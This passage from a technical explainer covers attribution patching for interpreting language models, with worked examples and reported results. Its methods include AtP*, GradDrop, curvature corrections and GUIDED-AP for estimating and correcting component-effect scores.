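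Attention heads can be less predictable. Zhang and Wang describe a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 that helps detect repeated names. It ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. A researcher who checked only the top 20 heads would miss it, but checking the top 30 would find it and correct its rank. A longer shortlist doesn't help when a component's estimate is close to zero.

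### Scoring edges

Nanda's attribution patching brought this kind of estimate to the study of language models in 2023. Similar formulas already existed for pruning, where engineers remove the parts of a network that contribute least. Syed and colleagues then applied the estimate to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. A score for a head shows how much the head matters, while scores for its edges also show which later components use its output. If an edge carries the value e on the original input and e′ on the contrasting one, its score is

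|(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e|,

where L is the output score. One backward pass is again enough for all edges. Edge attribution patching averages these scores over prompt pairs and keeps the k highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

Syed and colleagues tested the method on three tasks for which other researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand. For each k, they counted how many edges of the known circuit the method found and how many other edges it wrongly included. They mainly compared it with ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and deletes those that barely change the output. Edge attribution patching had the best overall trade-off between correct and incorrect edges on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence was better on the third.

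This is surprising because the estimates agreed only weakly with the exact effects in the docstring model (R² = 0.27, fitted slope 0.531).

This is probably because finding a circuit requires only a rough ordering of the edges. Halving every estimate would leave the order unchanged. A few extreme errors can also greatly lower R² without moving many edges into or out of the circuit. On the John-and-Mary task, edges in the known circuit tended to have scores further from zero, and only six edges outside it had scores beyond ±0.25. The edge scores are therefore good enough for making a shortlist but poor measurements of how much each edge matters. The known circuits are also an imperfect standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, because the people who found them may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones.

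Since the estimates are too high for some edges, checking them with interventions should help. Syed and colleagues used edge attribution patching to remove the lowest-scoring edges of the docstring model, then ran ACDC on the rest. This recovered the circuit better than edge attribution patching alone, and they recommend this order for future work.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

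False negatives are harder to deal with, and Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* to reduce them. They found two common causes of misleadingly small estimates and proposed a fix for each.

One cause is saturated attention. The weight that an attention head puts on an earlier position depends on how well a "query" vector at the current position matches a "key" vector at the earlier one. A softmax turns these matches into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is its match with the query relative to the other keys. This curve is almost flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1.

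Suppose a patch lowers z from 6 to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the gradient at z = 6 is 0.0025, so it predicts a change of −0.020, about 45 times too small.

The repair recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. For a patched query, the new estimate is

Σₖ (wₖ′ − wₖ) · ∂L/∂wₖ,

where wₖ is the original weight on position k and wₖ′ is the weight after the patch. A patched key changes the weights for every query that reads it, so its estimate adds up this sum over all of those queries. The repair takes less computation than two forward passes for all keys and queries together, because it doesn't rerun the later layers.

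The other cause is cancellation. A component can influence the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the exact total is +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, giving −9.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is a hundred times too small.

Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which runs one backward pass per layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute values of a component's estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because a component gets no estimate on the pass that zeroes its own layer's gradient.

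Suppose a network has 12 layers and a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect of −9. Leaving out that layer gives an estimate of 10, leaving out the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten passes gives 0.01. The score is then (10 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.92, which would probably put the component on the shortlist. The researcher still has to measure the component's effect, because the score has no sign and is close to the exact effect here only by coincidence.

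Kramár and colleagues tested both repairs on Pythia-12B, an open language model. They asked the model for Barcelona's country in one prompt and Beijing's in the contrasting prompt. Recomputing the attention weights produced most of the improvement for the parts of attention heads. For neurons, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives.

To check whether cancellation had caused these misses, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that the indirect routes cancelled most of the direct effect. Two of the three neurons they highlight had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its indirect routes. Two of the three neurons fit the explanation well, but three neurons are not much evidence.

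Cancellation often depends on the exact wording of a prompt, so GradDrop helps less when the researcher averages over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues make different recommendations for different settings:

| Setting | Recommended estimate |
|---|---|
| One prompt pair | Both repairs |
| Many prompt pairs, parts of attention heads | Recomputed attention weights only |
| Many prompt pairs, neurons | Plain attribution patching |
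| Whole layers or groups of layers | Probably no gradients: patch directly |

They also score each neuron after its activation function. Patching before or after the function has the same actual effect, but the gradient estimate is more accurate afterwards because it doesn't approximate the function.

Neither repair would find component 2 in the example. Its term, 3t₂², contains no attention weights or canceling routes, and its slope at the start is zero.

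### Bounding what the shortlist missed

Because AtP* can still miss components, Kramár and colleagues add a test that doesn't use gradients. They set aside the shortlist and patch random subsets of the remaining components, including each one with probability p. For each component, they then compare the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that don't.

In the example, the components left after the three measurements are 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. With p = ½ and every possible subset, the averages are:

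| Component | Average effect with it | Average effect without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 2.35 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 3.85 | 2.35 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3.85 | 2.35 | 1.5 |

Component 2 now stands out. Components 7 and 8 also get nonzero scores. Neither has an effect on its own, but half of the subsets that contain one also contain the other. Kramár and colleagues prove that, when components interact in pairs, the expected difference is the exact effect plus p times the sum of the component's interactions. For component 7, that is 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5. They treat the extra term as a bias, but a researcher can also use it to notice pairs that single measurements would miss.

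A real network has too many subsets to try them all, so Kramár and colleagues try only a sample, which makes the differences noisy. For each component outside the shortlist, they test the hypothesis that its effect is at least some size θ. If they can reject this for every component with, say, 99% confidence, they can be 99% confident that the shortlist missed no effect of size θ or more. The smallest θ they can reject for every component is their upper bound on the effect of any component they missed.

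They tried this with shortlists of 1,024 components. In a case with one large false negative, they could detect it from the bound after a fairly small number of samples. In another case, with many prompts and no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added samples. The test takes relatively little compute with many prompts because each random subset can use a different prompt.

The bound is less reliable when components can substitute for each other. If the shortlist had omitted both components 4 and 5, each would have had an expected difference of 2 − ½ × 2 = 1, half its exact effect, and the bound could have been too low. A smaller p reduces this error, but each component then appears in fewer subsets, so the researcher needs more runs. The test also assumes that the measured effects roughly follow a normal distribution, which Kramár and colleagues found was usually true in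 their data.

Patching groups of components can also replace the gradient screen, which may be useful for large components such as whole layers. For a single prompt pair, Kramár and colleagues suggest dividing the components into fixed blocks, patching each block, and then individually measuring the members of the blocks with the largest effects. But a block can have a small effect because two important members cancel each other, so this method has false negatives too.

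### Newer ways to draw up the shortlist

Later methods keep the change in activation but replace the single gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares two of them. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (Hanna et al., 2024) averages the gradient along the path between the two inputs. Relevance patching (Jafari et al., 2025) needs only one backward pass. It replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules that pass importance back through the network while keeping the total the same from layer to layer.

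In the eight-component example, integrated gradients would rank component 2 first, with components 1, 7 and 8 tied for second. A researcher who could check only three components with interventions would not reach components 4 and 5, so their scores would stay at half of their exact effects.

The choice of method makes a large difference in real models. Li and Subramani used both methods on six tasks and five language models. The two methods' scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Li and Subramani also used each method to build a circuit for each task from the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. The two circuits for a task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either one when the components were attention heads and MLP blocks, and 16% when they were individual neurons.

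By comparison, the integrated-gradient circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their heads and blocks. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. These figures don't show which method is closer to the exact effects. A cautious researcher could shortlist the leading components from both methods and use patched runs to resolve the disagreements.

A shortlist doesn't require a contrasting input. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collect gradients with respect to the model's weights over several paraphrases of the same prompts. They find the main directions that these gradients share and rank attention heads and MLP weight matrices by how much each contributes to those directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, the ranking performed about as well as or better than edge attribution patching and its variants. This method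 avoids designing matched prompts, but its scores don't estimate the effect of any particular intervention. To check them, the researcher still has to choose a replacement value.

### Later findings about the repairs

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error in attribution patching to the downstream network. They argue that AtP* cannot fix this error because its corrections are local. When they corrected the estimates for MLP neurons using only the curvature of each neuron's own activation function, the errors were above 750%, worse than with no correction.

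However, that experiment doesn't test AtP* itself. Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring neurons after the activation function, and GradDrop deals with later layers. Zhang and Wang also left AtP* out of their main comparison because it scores components of a different size. Their argument applies better to the attention repair, which treats everything after the attention weights as linear.

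They did test another method, GIM, which changes how gradients pass through softmax and normalisation layers. GIM estimated the effects of single attention heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Its developers designed it to find circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, and it may still be useful for that, but a method that finds good circuits does not necessarily give accurate scores for single heads.

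### Why a better attribution cannot replace the check

A researcher with little time might prefer to skip the measurements and use a more sophisticated attribution method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can fail completely for questions about local behaviour, meaning how the output changes when one input feature moves a little from its actual value. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

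- Completeness: as with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the total change in output, here measured from the average over the reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For a model of the form f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … and a single reference input x′, the two properties together force the score of feature j to be fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(xⱼ′). This score depends on the values of fⱼ at xⱼ and xⱼ′ and gives no information about the slope of fⱼ at either point.

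Four small models illustrate this. Each has one feature, with an actual value of 1 and a reference value of 0, and outputs 0 at the reference. The slope changes when the feature reaches 0.8.

| Model | Slope from 0 to 0.8 | Slope above 0.8 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
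| D | −0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Models A, B and C all get an attribution of 1, but a small increase in the feature raises the output of A, lowers that of B and has no effect on C. Model D gets an attribution of 0 even though its output changes with the feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attribution scores and has to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "falls" with probability q is right with probability q when the output falls and 1 − q when it rises, so the two success rates add up to 1. According to the theorem, no way of reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total for every model the user might face.

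The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first, about the inputs, is that the feature can take any value in some interval around its actual value, and that the reference puts some weight outside the interval the user asks about. In the table, the user could ask about values between 0.8 and 1.2, and the reference value of 0 is outside that range.

The second assumption is that the models are flexible enough to behave the same way inside the interval but in many different ways outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere, so their attributions do reveal how the output changes.

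This is a worst-case result, and a trained network may be better behaved than models B and D. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear methods also fail often on average over a family of random polynomials, and in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. The theorem gives no error rate for any particular network, but it rules out some common readings of the scores. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a clinical trial's result. Model D shows why that conclusion doesn't follow.

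The theorem does not cover plain gradients because they are not complete. For the four models, the gradients at the actual value are 1, −1, 0 and 1, which correctly describe the effect of any sufficiently small change. They can still mispredict the effect of larger changes, as they do for components 2 and 3.

The theorem does not cover exact checks either, for a different reason. It applies to conclusions drawn only from the attribution scores, whereas a check runs the model again at a new point. Running the four models with the feature set to 1.1 gives outputs of 1.1, 0.9, 1 and 0.1, which shows the effect of that change in each model.

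However, the check has to make the change that the question is about. Replacing the feature with its reference value lowers the output of A, B and C by 1 each, so the replacement can't distinguish them any better than the attribution did. Patching gives the exact effect of that replacement but little information about smaller changes. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If an applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would help, the bank has to run its model with a slightly higher income.

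## Correcting the scores that were not measured

Measuring a component by intervention corrects only that component's score. In the eight-component example, the score for component 2 was still off by 3 after three measurements. Two papers from 2026 also try to correct the unmeasured scores. Zhang and Wang use curvature, while Zhang, Zheng and Wang's method, GUIDED-AP, uses a small sample of exact measurements.

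### The error as curvature

Suppose component i moves from its original value to its replacement while the researcher leaves everything else alone. Write f(s) = F(s·eᵢ) for the output score after a fraction s of the move. The exact effect is f(1) − f(0), and the gradient estimate is the initial slope, f′(0). Taylor's theorem then gives the residual as

rᵢ = ½f″(0) + Φᵢ.

The first term is half of f″(0), the curvature at the start of the move. In terms of activations, f″(0) = δᵢᵀHδᵢ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to the numbers in component i's activation. For a single neuron, f″(0) is the second derivative times the square of the change.

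The remainder Φᵢ is there because the curvature itself changes along the way:

Φᵢ = ∫₀¹ (1 − s)(f″(s) − f″(0)) ds.

Zhang and Wang assume that the Hessian changes no faster than some rate L along the path. Then f″(s) differs from f″(0) by at most L·s·‖δᵢ‖³, where ‖δᵢ‖ is the length of the change in activation. The integral of s(1 − s) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so

|Φᵢ| ≤ L‖δᵢ‖³/6.

Doubling the change in activation multiplies the curvature term by 4 and the bound on the remainder by 8. A correction that adds only the curvature term is therefore most accurate for small changes.

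Because nobody knows L in advance, Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points on each path. The resulting bound held for 82% of combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound can fail because three points may miss the place where the curvature changes fastest. In GPT-2, it failed especially often in the first layer.

### Adding the curvature to the score

The full Hessian of an activation with 64 numbers has 4,096 entries, but the correction needs only the curvature in the direction of the patch. A Hessian-vector product gives this without building the matrix:

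1. Run the model and compute the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation, keeping the record of the calculation so that the gradient can itself be differentiated.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient and δᵢ. This is the usual estimate gᵢ.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation, treating δᵢ as fixed. The result is the vector Hδᵢ.
4. Take the dot product of this vector and δᵢ, halve it and add it to gᵢ.

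For component 2 of the example, the slope is 6t₂, which is 0 at the start. The slope's derivative is 6, and half of that is the missing 3. For component 3, the slope is 4 − 6t₃ and its derivative is −6, so the correction is −3 and the score falls from 4 to 1.

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature to judge whether an estimate is trustworthy. Their reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the estimate:

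R = |δᵢᵀHδᵢ| / (2|gᵢ|).

A high R is bad, despite its name. An R near 0 means the curvature hardly matters, and an R near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. If the estimate is 0, they treat R as infinite.

| Component | Gradient estimate | Half the curvature | R | Corrected score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | infinite | 3 | 3 |
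| 3 | 4 | −3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 each | 0 | 0 | 2 each | 2 each |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 each | 0 | infinite | 0 each | 0 each |

All the corrected scores are exact because F contains no power higher than a square, so every remainder is zero. Components 7 and 8 also get an infinite R, although their scores were already right. This could be useful, since a researcher who investigates them further might discover that they work as a pair.

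Computing each component's own curvature takes a separate product, so GPT-2's 144 attention heads need 144 products. A single product can shift all components at once, but it also includes their interactions, which can change what the scores mean. In the example, the joint product gives component 4 a correction of −1, half of its interaction with component 5, and component 7 a correction of 1.5, half of its interaction with component 8. The corrected scores are 1 for component 4 and 1.5 for component 7. These are the integrated gradients from the earlier table, while the exact effects are 2 and 0.

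Zhang and Wang define the correction by each component's own curvature, but their implementation notes describe computing all the corrections from one joint product. Their timings also fit the joint version, since for all components on one prompt in Pythia-410M, the gradient estimates took 0.8 seconds and the corrected scores took 2.2 seconds. Anyone who reuses the method should compare its scores with exact effects for a few components that probably interact.

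Random signs can separate a component's own curvature from its interactions. The researcher shifts all components at once, gives each shift a random plus or minus sign, and multiplies each component's entry in the product by its own sign. Component 2 always gets 6. Component 4 gets −2 when its sign agrees with component 5's and +2 when it doesn't, which averages to the correct value of 0. However, each random draw of signs gives a noisy result. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured this noise for the attention heads of Qwen3-8B on the John-and-Mary task, it was typically 5.8 times the head's own curvature with 32 heads and 77 times with all 1,152 heads.

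### Several smaller steps

Softmax, normalisation layers and activation functions are all nonlinear in ways that a quadratic cannot capture. In the attention example from the previous section, the curve is so flat at the start that adding the curvature term changes the estimate only from −0.020 to −0.098, while the exact change is −0.878.

Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the move into K equal steps. At the start of each step, they compute the slope and the curvature again:

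corrected score = Σₖ [ f′(k/K)/K + f″(k/K)/(2K²) ], for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1.

| Method | Estimated change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.020 |
| One step with curvature | −0.098 |
| Five steps | −0.920 |
| Ten steps | −0.888 |
| Exact | −0.878 |

Each step covers a distance of ‖δᵢ‖/K, so its remainder is at most L‖δᵢ‖³/(6K³). The K remainders add up to at most L‖δᵢ‖³/(6K²), so doubling the number of steps should cut the error to about a quarter. In the table, the error falls from 0.041 with five steps to 0.010 with ten.

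Multiple steps also help when the curve is flat at the start. For the ReLU function described earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), both the slope and the curvature are zero at x = 2, so a single step predicts no change. Five steps towards x = 0 start at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The last two begin where the slope is 1, and together they predict a change of −0.8, compared with the exact change of −1. Each step needs two backward passes, so five steps need ten.

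### How well the curvature correction works

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models ranging in size from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. They used the log-probability of the correct next token as the output score. For the John-and-Mary task they swapped the names, and for factual prompts they replaced one token with a random one. They measured the average error in the scores of the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

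| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | too slow |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | too slow |

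Five steps removed most of the error on GPT-2. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to activation changes so large that the cubic remainder outweighs the curvature term. Using five steps on that model brought the error slightly below that of the plain estimate.

The integrated gradients in the last column follow each head's own path, so they should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. But on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang still measured an error of 18.47% with 35 points. On Gemma-2-2B's factual prompts, the error of both methods levelled off at about 41%. More points would probably not remove the remaining error, which suggests that something other than curvature also contributes to the measured error on these tasks.

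The benefit also depends on the type of component. In tests with random replacement tokens, one step reduced the median error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for neurons patched before their activation function. For neurons patched after the function, the reduction was only 2% to 7%, because their estimates were already good. In Pythia-410M, the median error for these neurons fell from 4.3% to 4.0%.

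Better scores can change which components enter a circuit. L4H11, a head in layer 4 of GPT-2, ranked 7th by exact effect (0.765) but 27th by gradient estimate (0.174). One correction step raised its score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. The score was still only about half of the exact effect, but a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would now include it. For the whole task, the corrected top 20 included all of the heads in the exact top 20, compared with 95% before the correction.

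The order of the other heads hardly changed. Kendall's rank correlation with the exact effects over all 144 heads was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after. On Pythia-410M, the single step overshot for a few heads, which lowered the top five's score on a standard ranking measure from a perfect 1.00 to 0.70.

### Correcting only the suspicious scores

Zhang and Wang suggest computing R for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 on GPT-2's John-and-Mary task, they kept 97% of the improvement from correcting everything, using 28% of the computation. L4H11 had an R of 1.32 (the correction of 0.230 divided by the estimate of 0.174), so they would have corrected it at any reasonable threshold.

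Selecting components by R saves less computation than it appears to. R contains the curvature term, so a researcher who knows a component's R has already computed its one-step correction and only needs to add it. The figure of 28% seems to include the corrections applied but not the computation of R. Selecting by R makes more sense when the next step takes more computation, such as a five-step correction or an exact measurement.

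The threshold also affects how much the error falls. With a threshold of 0.3, Zhang and Wang selected 7% of the components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. This reduced the median error by 10%, 24% and 30% respectively, compared with 72% to 90% when they corrected every attention head.

They also tested how well R predicts large errors, using 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M. With the same threshold, they flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so R is better for choosing which components to check than which to discard.

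### Learning the error from a sample

Zhang, Zheng and Wang do not calculate the curvature of each component. With GUIDED-AP, they measure a set S of components exactly and estimate a correction cᵢ for the others:

- score of i = Δᵢ, if i is in S;
- score of i = gᵢ + cᵢ, if it is not.

The simplest version works on a single prompt and gives every unmeasured component the same correction. For the neurons in one layer, with a budget of 256 measurements, it goes as follows:

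1. Sort the neurons by the size of their gradient estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Draw eight neurons at random from each group and patch them. These 64 neurons are the pilot.
3. Find the median of their residuals.
4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
5. Report the exact effects of the 256 measured neurons, and add the median residual to the estimates of all the others.

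Sampling from every group ensures that the pilot includes neurons with both small and large estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, however, a uniform random sample did about as well.

Using the median rather than the mean matters more. The median is the single shift that minimises the sum of absolute errors in the pilot, and a few extreme residuals hardly affect it. With a pilot of 64 on the subject-verb agreement task, the median lowered the average error by 19.2% and the mean by only 10.4%, compared with using the whole budget on the largest estimates.

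A common shift can help only if most residuals have the same sign. In about half of the combinations of prompt and layer in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the residuals did. In the eight-component example, the residuals are 3, −3 and six zeros, so the median is 0 and the method would change nothing. Correcting for curvature would fix both nonzero residuals, because it adjusts each component separately.

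### Why the largest components make a poor sample

Components with large effects can have different errors from ordinary ones, so the median residual of the largest estimates may be a poor correction for the scores that were not measured. The pilot is meant to avoid this problem, but it uses measurements that could have gone to the largest estimates.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons. The ten with the largest estimates each have a residual of −0.2. Of the remaining 990, a third have a residual of 0, a third 0.01 and a third 0.02. After the researcher measures the top ten, the rest have a total error of 9.9.

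| Shift applied to the other 990 | Total error |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9 |
| −0.2, from the top ten | 207.9 |
| 0.01, from a representative sample | 6.6 |

The shift from the top ten has the wrong sign and is far too large. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found the same problem in real models, though in a milder form. They took the median residual of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates in Gemma-2-9B and applied it to the rest. With the error after checking alone set at 1, the results were:

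| Task | Shift from the largest estimates | Shift from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Factual | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.80 | 0.81 |

Across three models and three tasks, the shift from the largest estimates increased the error in eight of nine cases.

They also prove a formula for when a pilot is worthwhile. The pilot's gain is the improvement from the best possible common shift, minus both the loss from estimating that shift with a small sample and the error that the displaced checks would have removed. On Gemma-2-9B, the pilot's median achieved 96% to 97% of the improvement from the best shift, and the displaced checks would have removed little error. Pilots of 32 or 64 neurons worked slightly better than pilots of 16 or 128 on most tasks.

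### Lower error, but the same top ten

To make the comparison fair, Zhang, Zheng and Wang gave the baseline as much running time as GUIDED-AP and let it spend that time checking the largest estimates. GUIDED-AP reduced the average error in all nine settings:

| Model | John and Mary | Factual | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
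| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The results for Qwen3-32B come from fewer prompts, with only ten for the John and Mary task. On Gemma-2-9B, which was tested with 100 prompts per task, GUIDED-AP had the lower error on at least 96 prompts in each task.

The effects of single neurons are small enough that rounding matters. Zhang, Zheng and Wang recomputed the exact effects on Gemma-2-9B with higher precision in the final step, and the gains fell to 10.1%, 23.4% and 15.4%. The gains returned to between 16% and 25% when they also used the more precise values for the pilot.

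GUIDED-AP didn't improve the list of the ten most important neurons, because both methods found nearly all of them. Those neurons usually have large estimates, so both methods measure them exactly. Shifting all the unmeasured scores by the same amount also keeps their order, apart from ties and scores near zero that change sign. The lower average error comes from small adjustments to more than 14,000 neurons that would not enter a top-ten explanation.

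GUIDED-AP can still save time for someone who needs accurate scores for a whole layer. On the John-and-Mary task, it brought the error below 1% in 2.1 seconds per layer, compared with 16.4 seconds for checking alone. On subject-verb agreement, however, it took 1.3 seconds to reach that target, compared with 0.4 seconds for checking alone. On factual prompts, it missed the target with an error of 1.2%.

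Zhang, Zheng and Wang also compared GUIDED-AP with the curvature correction on 30 prompts per task. The errors are percentages of the total effect, and the times are in seconds per layer of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Error, John and Mary | Time | Error, factual | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates | 1.474% | 0.29 | 1.828% | 0.28 |
| Checking the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 | 1.725% | 1.29 |
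| Curvature, one step | 1.321% | 18.69 | 1.758% | 18.70 |
| Curvature, five steps | 1.313% | 169.23 | 1.757% | 169.15 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 | 1.230% | 1.30 |
| Measuring every neuron | 0 | 125.24 | 0 | 53.43 |

Here the five-step correction took longer than measuring every neuron in the layer. But the comparison favours GUIDED-AP, because the curvature methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. Even a perfect correction could do no better than measuring those 256 exactly, and most of the error was in the other neurons, which only GUIDED-AP adjusted. The results are good evidence against correcting individual neurons by curvature, but they provide little evidence about attention heads.

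### Learning from earlier prompts

If a component's estimate is wrong in the same way on many prompts, measurements on a few prompts can improve its average score on all the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested this with the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each task, they made 1,600 exact measurements spread over 50 prompts. They computed each head's average gradient estimate on 100 new prompts and added the mean of its measured residuals. Heads without measurements kept their average estimates.

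They used the mean here rather than the median because the target was an average. Suppose a head's residual is 0 on nine prompts out of ten and 1 on the tenth. Its average estimate is wrong by 0.1. Correcting by the mean residual would remove this error, but the median residual is 0, so correcting by it would change nothing.

On factual prompts, the correction reduced the error of the average scores by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5-7B, without any measurements on the new prompts. The measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. When the researchers averaged the measured effects and ignored the gradient estimates, the error was 6 to 15 times as large as with the correction. The gradient estimates evidently contain useful information, even when they need correcting.

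On the John-and-Mary task with Qwen2.5-7B, the same method increased the error by 52%. Zhang, Zheng and Wang think a likely cause is how they chose which heads to measure. On each prompt, they measured the heads with the largest estimates first, so they measured many heads only on prompts where those heads seemed important.

For example, suppose a head's residual is 0.3 on one prompt in five and −0.05 on the others. Its average residual is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02. If the head has a large estimate only on the prompts where its residual is 0.3, the researcher measures it only there and adds 0.3 to its average score. The error in the average score then grows from 0.02 to 0.28. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the average residual and is less than twice as large. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias but use more measurements on heads with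 little effect.

Earlier prompts can also help decide which components to measure on a new prompt. Here the size of the error matters more than its sign. A head with a residual of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the others needs no correction on average, but its score is badly wrong on every prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang therefore fit a separate model to predict the size of each residual.

Correcting the unmeasured scores had mixed results compared with using the same total computation to check more of the largest estimates. The comparison assumed an analysis of 10,000 prompts with 16 measurements on each. With Qwen3-8B, the correction reduced the error by 12% on the John-and-Mary task but increased it by 20% on factual prompts. Where the correction works, it begins to outperform extra checks on the average scores after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts. With only 100 prompts, extra checks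 were better in every setting.

They also tried learning from curvature instead of exact measurements, using the random-sign method. This reduced the error of the average scores on factual prompts by 46%, less than exact measurements did. Curvature was better at choosing which heads to measure on factual prompts with a budget of 128 measurements per prompt, lowering the error by 31% to 35%. However, on that task with Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements.

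### Choosing a correction

The right method depends on what the scores are for. To find only the largest effects, a researcher can often rank the components by gradient and check the top of the list. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with exact effects for the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The two top-20 lists overlapped by 95%, although the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. Correcting the estimates could therefore have improved the top-20 list only slightly.

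The curvature correction is worth trying for attention heads near the boundary of a circuit if there are too many heads to measure exactly. Five steps are safer than one, given the result on Pythia-410M. For accurate scores across thousands of neurons, GUIDED-AP is faster and removes more of the error. Its version for many prompts suits long analyses of one task if the measurements cover a fair sample of the prompts. Neither correction can replace experiments that patch several components together, because both estimate the effect of changing one component alone.

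Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang are authors of both papers, and no independent group seems to have replicated either correction yet. The closest outside support for correcting curvature comes from *Whose Effect Is It?*, which takes the gradient halfway through the change. This is also exact for a quadratic function if each component follows its own path. For component 2, the slope at the midpoint is 6 × ½ = 3. The paper derives that, on mirrored sets of prompts, the usual estimate's error is about twice the midpoint error and has the opposite sign. This supports the idea that curvature matters but doesn't test the Hessian-vector method.

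Other evidence suggests that results from one model may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with exact effects in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, where the estimates for several layers were close to zero or slightly positive even though the exact effects were strongly negative. Adding the same constant to every estimate would not fix this, because it would leave the correlation unchanged. A small random sample of exact measurements can reveal that a model's gradient estimates are unusable, so it is useful even if the researcher never applies a correction.

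## Merging both signals into one score per input feature

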